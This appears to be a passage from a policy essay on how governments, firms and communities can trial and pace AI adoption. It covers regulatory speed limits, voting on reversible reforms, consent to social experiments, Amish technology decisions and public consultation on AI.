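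Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption gives a very different answer with the same numbers. Suppose a laboratory would have a 50 per cent chance of detecting harm during the first period, whether or not anyone had adopted the technology. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30 per cent, the planner should adopt nothing in the first period, because waiting is worth 0.36, more than any level of early adoption. Adopting nothing remains best as long as the laboratory's chance of detecting harm is at least about 19 per cent.

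Before arguing about speed, a regulator should ask how people are likely to discover each harm. For a model that might help criminals break into computers, good laboratory tests are a reason to wait. For effects on work and schooling, Gans's assumption is closer to the truth. He points out that laboratory tests can reveal only the direct effects of a technology, not what happens once everybody has adjusted to it.

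Gans also considers ways to limit the damage when AI causes harm, such as better social security for people who lose their jobs. These measures make adoption safer, but they also make learning less valuable because there is less damage to avoid. So when adoption is reversible, a planner who spends more on them has less reason to adopt quickly in order to learn. Gans also wants governments to fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that society can switch if the dominant design proves harmful. Nuclear power is an example of the risk of lacking alternatives, because military needs shaped the industry's choice of reactors and later made safer designs hard to adopt.

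### Harm that appears only above a minimum scale

In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This is good advice if small experiments can reveal those harms. In his model they can, because a trial at a tenth of full scale is a tenth as likely to reveal harm as full adoption. But a fall in wages across an occupation may not appear at all until a large share of employers have adopted AI.

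Suppose the chance of harm is 35 per cent, adoption is irreversible, and the other numbers are as before. If every increase in use makes harm easier to find, the planner should start at about 46 per cent of full adoption. Starting there has an expected value of about +0.09, so the trial is worth running even though the technology has a negative expected value when the planner can learn nothing.

Now suppose that no harm shows until adoption reaches 90 per cent, and that from there on the planner detects it with the same probability as before. She would learn nothing from a trial at 46 per cent and would be worse off for running it. The smallest informative trial is at 90 per cent, and its value is about −0.03. By then she is committed to almost the whole technology, so she would discover the harm too late to save much, and she should not start. The best trial is worth running as long as harm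 begins to show below about 84 per cent adoption.

Trials can also be too small to be useful in Gans's original version, where harm can show at any scale. At a 35 per cent chance of harm, a trial at less than about 7 per cent of full adoption can't change the planner's decision, because she would still be too worried to expand even if no harm appeared. A pilot on one bus route might be too small in this way, however carefully the council runs it.

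If adoption is reversible, the minimum scale needed to detect harm doesn't matter. The planner should adopt fully for one period, whether harm shows at 1 per cent adoption or at 90, because she can switch the technology off afterwards. This policy is worth about 0.5. In practice, though, changes that show up only at 90 per cent adoption are likely to be among the hardest to undo.

Better measurement can lower the minimum scale. Researchers who compare whole areas, as in the French study of job-search help, can detect harm that an ordinary pilot of the same size would miss. Paying for such a design can make a trial worth starting when it otherwise wouldn't be.

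### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed a single planner who controls adoption and knows everything there is to know, but companies set the pace and know more about their products than regulators do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on harm can't fully solve this problem, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one expects. They propose first deciding whether to release a system at once or test it in a sandbox, then using any test results to decide whether to release it to the public or withdraw it.

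*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can scale up its technology in many steps and learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass at the same scale. The two kinds of learning can interact. Some side effects might become visible only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a large short trial nor a long small one would reveal them. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and the company cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain more than society does if all goes well.

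The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They find that the regulator should set a ceiling on the technology's scale at each date and raise it as favourable evidence comes in. It works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information.
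2. It makes that path the ceiling. The company may expand more slowly but not faster.
3. As time passes and use grows, the regulator learns more and recalculates the ceiling. Good news lets it rise sooner, and bad news holds it where it is.

In Gans's example where adoption can't be reversed and the chance of harm is 30 per cent, the regulator would cap adoption at 59 per cent in the first period. If no harm was found, the cap would then rise to 100 per cent. If harm was found, it would stay at 59 per cent, because the regulator can't undo what companies have already adopted.

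A regulator that lets the company choose any speed below the ceiling does no worse on average than one that sets the speed itself. The company is keener to expand than society is, so if it holds back, it has probably learned something discouraging, and society benefits from its caution even more than the company does. If it has no such information, it will go as fast as the ceiling allows, which is the speed the regulator would have chosen.

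Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules that do this well, only the moving ceiling remains worth following at every later stage. A regulator using another rule could have good reason to abandon it halfway through, and a company that foresaw this could change its behaviour to get easier terms. The moving ceiling is therefore useful for governments that can't bind their successors.

The guarantee depends on what the regulator knows, so a regulator that knew nothing about wages or loneliness would calculate a ceiling without them. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling. Their model would not necessarily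 have supported a pause, since the best ceiling at any moment can be high enough that no company reaches it.

They add that going slowly gives people time to prepare, for instance by passing laws or doing safety research. In their extended model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but is less likely to when it is used at large scale. A moving ceiling is still the best rule in this model, but waiting helps even when nobody learns from it.

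### Firms that pilot early and commit late

A company deciding whether to install AI in its own offices faces a smaller version of the same choice. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, compares deploying now, running a pilot and waiting. Deployment brings income immediately but ties the company to today's technology, so it will capture only part of any later improvement. A pilot brings in no income, but staff learn how to use AI in their own work. Waiting costs nothing, but staff don't gain that experience. After piloting or waiting, the company sees how good the technology has become before deciding whether to deploy.

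Tewari works out examples with invented numbers. The technology's quality today is set at 1. The first column shows its expected quality later, the second shows the share of the improvement that an early system would capture, and the remaining columns show the value of each action.

| Expected later quality | Share captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
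| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If the early system is hard to upgrade, the company should run a pilot, and faster progress makes the pilot's advantage much larger because today's version will soon be out of date. If the system is easy to upgrade, the company should deploy it. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can be a reason to commit later, but their reason was that a better technology could do more damage.

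A pilot is better than waiting only if what people learn from it is worth more than the pilot costs. Staff may watch an impressive demonstration of one model and learn nothing they can use with the next. Tewari recommends studying things likely to outlast the current model, such as which cases need human judgment and how to measure the quality of the results. Companies should also decide in advance which results would lead them to deploy and which would lead them to give up. Before the first driverless bus runs, the council could likewise write down which findings would make it keep the drivers.

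The numbers don't come from an actual company, and the main version of the model leaves out competitors. In a simple extension, a company that loses customers while it waits should deploy earlier. Tewari also assumes that easily upgraded systems cost nothing extra, although they usually cost more to build.

This advice is meant to protect a company's own options. If ten thousand companies each run a pilot in a tenth of their offices, each can still withdraw, but a tenth of the country's office work has already changed. The companies' suppliers and trainees will have started to adapt. No company has to count those effects when it decides to expand.

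### Preparing to regulate without slowing adoption

Winter and Bullock apply option value to governments in a strategy they call radical optionality. They argue that governments should start hiring experts and setting up secure ways of sharing information before they know whether they will need them, because both take years. They reject strict rules now because they think governments are bad at predicting what a new technology will need. They also reject leaving AI to the market, because they think a truly transformative AI would have military uses and so would require some regulation.

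Their proposal is radical in how much it would spend. If AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, even a 5 per cent chance that a programme improves the outcome would justify its cost many times over. They would be far more careful about measures that slow innovation, so their list consists mainly of ways to gather information, including reports by developers to governments, protection for whistleblowers and independent tests of models. They say that one reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

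Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update quickly. A Californian bill passed in 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model, apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency revise such definitions, and they suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

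Better information would help a regulator set the kind of ceiling Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, and a rule with a trigger could impose it. But radical optionality preserves the government's ability to act, which doesn't ensure that society can go back. Winter and Bullock would mostly let adoption continue at the speed companies choose. In Gans's terms, they would improve the chance of discovering harm without reducing how much of the technology people were stuck with. For example, a well-staffed agency might learn in 2030 that AI tutors had made pupils worse at reasoning, but by then few teachers might remember how to run a class without them.

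Winter and Bullock could reply that slowing adoption also has downsides. They argue that restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because authoritarian states would carry on, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They also think their proposals are more likely to become law than a ban. In a shorter piece, Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident in the benefits of strict regulation will think the strategy doesn't go far enough. He also admits that libertarians may fear that agencies with new powers will find reasons to use them, and he can't promise that they won't.

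### What happens when preferences change

All of these models take preferences as fixed. In Gans's model, the planner doesn't know whether the technology is harmful, but she knows from the start how much she would mind if it were. Each model also has a single decision-maker, whether a planner, regulator or company, so none of them covers how to decide when voters disagree.

Changing preferences first affect the evidence, because people who have got used to a harm may stop reporting it. Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, treats the absence of bad news as good news. In his example of irreversible adoption, a planner who starts with a 30 per cent chance of harm and finds none at 59 per cent adoption can lower her estimate to 15 per cent. If half of the harm she would otherwise have discovered goes unreported, she should lower it only to 23 per cent. If she doesn't realise that people have adapted,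 she will expand adoption too confidently.

Changing preferences can also make a reversible technology irreversible in practice. In an earlier example, immediate full adoption was worth 0.73 because the planner could switch the technology off if it proved harmful. But after one period, people may mind the harm less and put the damage at 0.9 instead of 3. They would then think the benefit of 1 outweighs the damage, and would keep the technology even after learning that it is harmful.

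Full adoption is then worth only 0.19 by the values people had at the start, the same as if they had been physically unable to go back, but about 1.39 by the values they end up with. The planner could not decide which figure to use by collecting more data on the harm, because people before and after the trial could agree on all the facts and still differ in their values. Pettigrew's method of averaging across past and future selves would produce a figure in between, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and people would probably choose different ones before and after the trial.

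## Who decides after the trial, and when

A town's residents gain and lose different things from the same buses. Somebody has to turn their verdicts into one decision before the town commits itself. Voting is the obvious method, but voters can have good reasons to refuse a trial that would help most of them. Once a trial has started, it can also lead to an outcome that a majority would not have chosen.

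### Reforms that people oppose and then defend

In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, business owners had little enthusiasm for opening the economy to foreign trade. Authoritarian governments opened it anyway, and business owners then became the policy's strongest supporters. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this can happen even when everyone is rational and knows exactly how much the country as a whole will gain, as long as people don't know beforehand who the winners will be.

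Their example, converted into euros, has 100 workers. Forty work in industries that the reform will help, and each will gain €2,000 a year. The other 60 work in industries that will shrink. Of these, 20 will find better work and also gain €2,000, while 40 will lose €2,000. So 60 people gain, 40 lose, and the country is €40,000 a year better off. But nobody in the shrinking industries knows which 20 will gain. Each worker there has a one-in-three chance of gaining €2,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, an average loss of €667, so all 60 vote against the reform. Office workers who hear that AI will create more good jobs than it destroys are in a similar position.

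The 60 would refuse a trial too, even though it would show them whether they were winners. They can foresee that the 20 winners among them would then join the 40 in the growing industries and vote to make the reform permanent. Agreeing to the trial is therefore the same gamble as agreeing to the reform.

The winners could compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid €1,500 a year into a fund, each of the 40 losers could receive €2,250, and everybody would be better off. The doubters would then vote yes if they believed the promise. After the reform, however, the winners would have a majority and could vote to keep their money. To make the promise credible, a government should set the compensation aside before the trial begins.

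Voters may also pass a bad reform because they don't know who will lose from it. Suppose 10 workers are sure to gain €3,000 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain €3,000 each and 70 will lose €670 each, but again nobody knows which. Each of the 90 can expect to gain about €146, so everyone votes yes, and 70 people regret it. Fernandez and Rodrik note that these voters can repeal the reform once they see the results, whereas a country that rejects a good reform never learns what it would have gained.

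But the 70 may not vote for repeal. Ciccone's reply, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it favours. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it if they had known in advance how they would fare. A translator who has retrained to correct machine translations has a reason to vote to keep the machines, although she might have preferred to go on translating.

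### Losing control of an experiment

People who vote for a trial give up some control over what follows it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) identifies two risks. In a "loser trap", those who benefit from a change become numerous enough to impose it on everyone else. In "winner frustration", people discover that they benefit from the change, but the others outvote them and reverse it.

A simple case shows how these risks can deter people from holding a trial. Three villages share one bus contract. The present service is worth 100 to each of them. A driverless service would be worth 120 to a village it suited and nothing to a village it didn't, and each village has an even chance of being suited, independently of the others. A short, free trial would show each village whether the service suited it, and the three would then vote.

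A village that could decide for itself after the trial would keep the new buses if they suited it and return to the old service if they didn't. The trial would then be worth 110 on average, more than the 100 the village already has. Under majority rule, a village has a three in eight chance that the new service suits it and at least one other village, in which case it gets 120. It has a one in eight chance that the service suits only the other two, which outvote it and leave it with nothing. In the remaining half of cases, the old service returns and the village gets 100. The average is 95, less than each village already has, so all three refuse the trial.

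They would accept it if all three had to agree to keep the new buses, but that rule isn't always better. If the buses were worth 180 to a village they suited, requiring unanimity would too often let one village block a service that was very good for the other two.

| Value to a village the buses suit | Village decides alone | Majority decides | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | 95 | 102.5 |
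| 180 | 140 | 117.5 | 110 |

In Strulovici's full model, people discover one by one that they benefit, and no fixed voting rule is best in every case. He proposes raising the number of votes needed to continue, on a timetable that everyone accepts at the start, because the number of people who know they benefit should grow if the change is good. For example, a council might continue its driverless buses after six months if 40 per cent of residents were in favour, but require 60 per cent after two years.

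The problem is worse in a large electorate, where a single voter has almost no influence over what happens after the trial and so votes as if there were nothing to learn from it. In his basic model, Strulovici assumes that one person's experience reveals nothing about anyone else's prospects. This is too pessimistic for many uses of AI, since parents, for example, can learn from how an AI tutor worked for other people's children. He finds that sharing control still weakens the incentive to experiment when people's prospects are linked. But if people can receive bad news as well as good, a group may also continue an experiment for too long.

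Real groups may cope better than the theory predicts. *Collective experimentation* reports a laboratory study in which groups played a simplified version of this game. Some groups could vote partway through an experiment, by simple majority. Others had to follow the theoretically best rule, which did not allow such votes. The groups that could vote did better. People playing a short game have much less to lose than a bus driver does, but the result is a reason not to take votes away from participants based on a model alone.

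### A first step that people can take back

After communism, the governments of Eastern Europe had to decide whether to reform everything at once or in stages. Dewatripont and Roland (1995) argue in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* that voters may accept a gradual programme even if they would refuse a sudden one, because they can still change their minds.

Suppose a government wants to free prices and then sell the state's factories. There is an even chance that the whole package would leave everyone better off by 10, and an even chance that it would leave everyone worse off by 12. Adopting it all at once is worth −1 on average, so voters refuse. The government then proposes to free prices first. Half a reform works badly and costs everyone 1, and the delay reduces the value of eventual success from 10 to 9. But voters find out whether the package will work, and if it won't,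 they can undo the first step at a further cost of 1. The gradual plan is worth

$$-1 + 0.5 \times 9 - 0.5 \times 1 = 3$$

so voters accept it. They would do so as long as undoing the first step cost less than 7. Like the planner in Gans's model, they are bolder when they can go back.

Trying a change gradually helps when people are unsure whether it will be good for the country. It does much less when they know how many will lose and are unsure only about who. In the models Grigoriadis describes in *Transition*, going gradually is then never better than acting all at once, because the first step reveals nothing about the total result. A government proposing an AI trial should therefore find out which doubt is holding people back. A reversible trial may persuade people who fear that AI tutors don't work, but compensation is more likely to persuade teachers who expect the tutors to work and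 fear for their jobs.

The order of the steps also matters. Dewatripont and Roland advise governments to begin with reforms that create supporters for the next ones. A council could start with driverless night buses, which would add a service without replacing any drivers. Passengers who came to depend on them might then support driverless buses during the day. This order is useful to a government that is sure it wants driverless buses, but it introduces bias if the government wants to learn what residents think. By the time residents vote on the second step, the first has given some of them a reason to support it.

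A government can also use control over the sequence to exploit voters. *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991) showed that a government which controls the agenda can win majority approval for plans that harm the majority over time, by threatening to assemble a different majority later. Suppose a council wants to automate the work of its drivers, clerks and call handlers, three groups of equal size. It offers the drivers and clerks poor terms and warns that, if they refuse, next year's plan will be generous to two groups and leave the third with nothing. Each fears being the third, so both accept. A company that decides which AI products to release, when and to whom has a similar advantage over its customers, who can respond only to the offer in front of them.

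Governments sometimes reverse reforms. Bulgaria liberalised its economy in 1991, then undid much of this between 1994 and 1997. *On the speed of the economic reform* (Merlevede and Schoors, 2005) used data from former communist countries to simulate fast and slow reform programmes, and found that even a small chance of reversal favoured the slow ones. The lesson for AI is limited because a government could choose how fast to sell its factories, but no government controls how fast companies around the world improve their models.

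### Whose consent a trial needs

A doctor can't enrol a patient in a drug trial without her agreement. A 2016 post on Philosophical Disquisitions asks why nobody held the iPhone to a similar standard. A new cancer drug would have needed about a decade of experiments before going on sale, but Apple simply launched a device that changed how billions of people spend their time.

In a textbook first published in 1983, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society and proposed that, like medical experiments, it should require informed consent. Van de Poel agrees that it is an experiment but thinks individual consent is the wrong test. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and if all of them had to consent, one person could veto something that would greatly benefit everyone else. A patient can refuse a drug without stopping others from taking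 it, but nobody can refuse the risk of a nuclear accident without also refusing it for others. For a truly new technology, the information a sensible person would want before agreeing may not exist yet.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of representatives could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel objects that they don't say whether the representatives must be unanimous. If so, any one representative still has a veto. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent.

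He replaces individual consent with four of his sixteen conditions. People must know about the experiment. A democratically legitimate body must approve it. Participants must be able to influence how it is set up, run, changed and stopped, and they must be able to withdraw. Because a majority could still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, he adds protection for the vulnerable, a fair division of risks and benefits, and compensation for any harm that can't be undone.

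The council could meet most of these conditions by announcing the pilot, voting on it in public, giving drivers and passengers seats on the committee that runs it, and keeping the old buses on parallel routes. Withdrawal would still be a problem for cyclists, who can't choose which buses they share the road with. The problem is larger with AI, because someone who never opens a chatbot may still compete for work with people who do, and her children's teachers may use one to mark essays. When the US government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6, officials were concerned with security, and nobody sought the agreement of people whose work the model might change.

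Somebody also has to decide who gets a vote. Stockholm's congestion charge won among the city's voters but lost when the votes from neighbouring municipalities that had held ballots were included. The people affected by a powerful AI model live all over the world, and no elected body represents them all.

### Try first, decide together

The Amish, Christian communities in North America best known for travelling by horse and buggy, have more experience than most people of deciding as a group which technologies to use. They accept some inventions. Donald Kraybill, who has studied them for decades, told Michigan Public (2013) that members generally try something out and leaders decide afterwards whether it is acceptable.

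Fourteen telephone companies started up in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, between 1898 and 1912, according to Umble (2003) in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*. Amish families installed telephones too, but in 1910, after a series of quarrels about gossip on the lines, they disconnected them as a group, as Nolt recounts in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Groups of families later built shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where they could call a vet but were less likely to chat at length.

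Decisions usually belong to the church district, which has sixteen to twenty households. Twice a year, before communion, its members review their rules, and each baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide alone, though he can delay a subject or ignore a change already creeping in. There is no formal trial period, but the rules often leave gaps in which members experiment for months or years. For instance, a rule may ban telephones from the house without saying how far away a shared one must be. Some experiments gradually become accepted, and the district asks members to give up others.

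Mobile phones have tested this system. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites without telephone lines, and many people saw them as a version of the business phones they already allowed. Later phones added cameras, messaging and the internet. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania then accepted a box that connects an ordinary cordless handset to the wireless network, and members with mobile phones gave them up. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar device in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. It runs off a car's cigarette lighter, is awkward to carry and can't send texts, so the crew shares it and everyone hears the calls.

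Small size makes this possible in several ways. Twenty households can see whether telephones are causing quarrels, and most of the people hurt by the gossip have a vote on the telephones. They also largely agree about what they want to protect. One minister, in an account summarised by Peaceful Societies, said that they ask how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church". A town of 50,000 has no such shared test. A district can also reverse a decision easily, because the rest of the country keeps the alternatives running. Families without cars or telephones can still hire a driver or ask a neighbour to call a doctor.

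The Amish also let other people take the early risks. "The Amish use us as an experiment," the researcher Jameson Wetmore said in an interview quoted by UnHerd. A country can do the same when a technology arrives elsewhere first, but humanity as a whole can't, because there is no other group to observe.

The system is less tidy in practice. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones even though their church forbade them, and one minister she knew had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as continuing negotiation more than hypocrisy. But Nolt quotes an Amish businessman who worried that internet-connected phones make people's choices private, so the community can't discuss them. Conversations with an AI assistant would be even harder for a district to notice. Ems also warns against copying the Amish model wholesale, because it comes with little formal schooling, strict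 gender roles, and the shunning of people the church expels.

Amish individuals have their own trial, and they decide before they commit, as they should. They join the church as adults, by baptism, and before that many teenagers go through a freer period called rumspringa. Some only attend youth gatherings, while others buy cars or smartphones. In 2014, parents in Lancaster who arranged a talk on the dangers of the internet knew that many of the young people already had phones. Someone who decides against baptism can usually stay in touch with her family, whereas a baptised member who leaves may be shunned.

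Most young Amish choose baptism, but this is weak evidence that they have compared two ways of life fairly. A nineteen-year-old who has driven a car for a year has not tried university, a career or a circle of friends outside the church. Nearly everyone she loves is in the church, and her upbringing has given her the values by which she judges both ways of life. She has learned more about the outside world in that time, but only what she could learn while living at home.

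### Different places, different arrangements

Amish districts don't have to agree with one another, and the roughly 40 Amish affiliations often reach different conclusions about the same device. A family that dislikes its district's rules can look for another district. Some philosophers have proposed organising society as a whole in a similar way. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that, because people are fallible, there should be "different experiments of living", so that anyone can see which ways of life are worth adopting. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like and are free to leave them, and no community can force its ideals on another.

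For AI, this would let one town hand its schools, buses and clinics to software while the next kept its teachers, drivers and nurses. People could visit both, compare them over many years and move to the one they preferred. Both arrangements would run at full local scale, and each would preserve the skills needed to return to it. Nobody would have to win a national vote, so the loser trap would be much less dangerous.

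Leaving must be a real option, however, and it is much harder for some people than for others. A young programmer can move to a town with human teachers more easily than a widow who looks after her grandchildren. Nozick recognised that children are a difficulty for his framework, since they don't choose the community that raises them and may grow up knowing little about the alternatives.

Spillovers are a more serious obstacle. Suppose bookkeepers in one region charge €100 for work that AI firms elsewhere do for €60. The region can vote to keep its bookkeepers, but their customers can still send their accounts to the AI firms. The more regions adopt AI, the more income a region loses by holding out. Residents of the last region to resist might vote for AI by a large majority, but that would show only that they preferred it to being the one poor region in a rich country. They might still have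 preferred that no region adopt it. The Amish avoid some of this pressure because they want less of what greater efficiency would let them buy, but even Amish contractors argued during the 2009 slump that they needed phones to compete.

States face the same pressure more severely. A government might accept slower growth to keep its citizens' jobs but be unwilling to fall behind a rival's army. Some dangers also cross borders without any trade. If one country allows a company to publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, a neighbour that bans it gains little protection. Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from attacking one another, and a world of AI experiments would need something similar for the most dangerous systems.

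Letting places make different choices about AI therefore works better for some uses than for others. A school can ban AI tutors, or a care home can decide not to offer AI companions, and each will get most of what it chose regardless of what other schools and care homes do. Towns could learn a lot from one another's choices. A larger group needs to decide about wages in a trade that anyone can do from anywhere, and about models that anyone can copy.

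### Asking the public about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

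This would put the public's decision before the commitment, and if nobody reached a decision, the technology would stay unbuilt. Staged releases have the opposite default. But the statement doesn't define buy-in. It could mean a majority in one country, a majority in every country or something close to unanimity, and as with the three villages, the choice of rule could determine the result. The public would also have to rely on forecasts and experience with weaker systems, since nobody can try superintelligence while its development is banned. Deciding without a trial may be acceptable if the danger is that a trial could not be stopped. The statement has no binding force unless governments act on it.

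The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a way to find out what people want from AI that could begin at once. Nathan Gardels quotes her proposal at length in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. AI companies already have conversations with around a billion people, more than any government or broadcaster has ever managed. Landemore would use their chatbots to ask users around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months this could produce a draft statement, broken down by region so that disagreements stayed visible. A slower stage would bring people together online to debate one another, with AI moderators. The slowest stage would hold citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could approve or replace the earlier drafts.

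Companies have tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta gathered almost 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions of harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than the company's standard version. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. None of these exercises obliged the companies to act on the results. Landemore complains that Anthropic's new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, again came from a small internal team with a few outside advisers.

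The chatbot survey is the only stage of Landemore's plan fast enough to come before many commitments, but it is also the easiest to distort. It would miss people who avoid AI. The chatbot would be interviewing users whose preferences it may have shaped, and its maker would count the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, so a model summarising the answers could distort them further. She wants an independent record and discussion among humans to correct such errors. The assemblies would do this best, but they would take years. If AI's time horizon kept doubling about every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it would double ten times during a three-year process. Landemore replies that there would at least be an early draft if time ran out, and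 that the later stages could otherwise revise it.

A revised draft helps only if someone can still act on it. California's public version of the middle stage is Engaged California, a state-hosted platform where residents discuss AI's effects on work. Unlike a company, the state can turn their conclusions into law, but it can't make firms in other states rehire people they have already replaced.

Polls are faster than any of these. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. This is useful to know before a commitment, and pollsters can repeat the question every few months to see whether experience changes people's views. But respondents don't have to say what they would give up for a slower pace, and a government can ignore the result. A majority might also want AI in general to slow down while each person still wants the newest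 model, similar to the conflict students had over TikTok.

All these proposals need a point of commitment, and with AI there may be no obvious one. A council commits on the day it signs a contract, but a country would come to depend on AI through thousands of purchases, redundancies and cancelled training courses, any of which could look too small to need a vote. A legislature could list in advance the events that would make it much harder to go back, such as the closure of the last college course for translators or a health service's decision to stop keeping records that staff can use without AI. It could then require a public vote before each one, and hold the assemblies and polls early enough for voters to hear the results.
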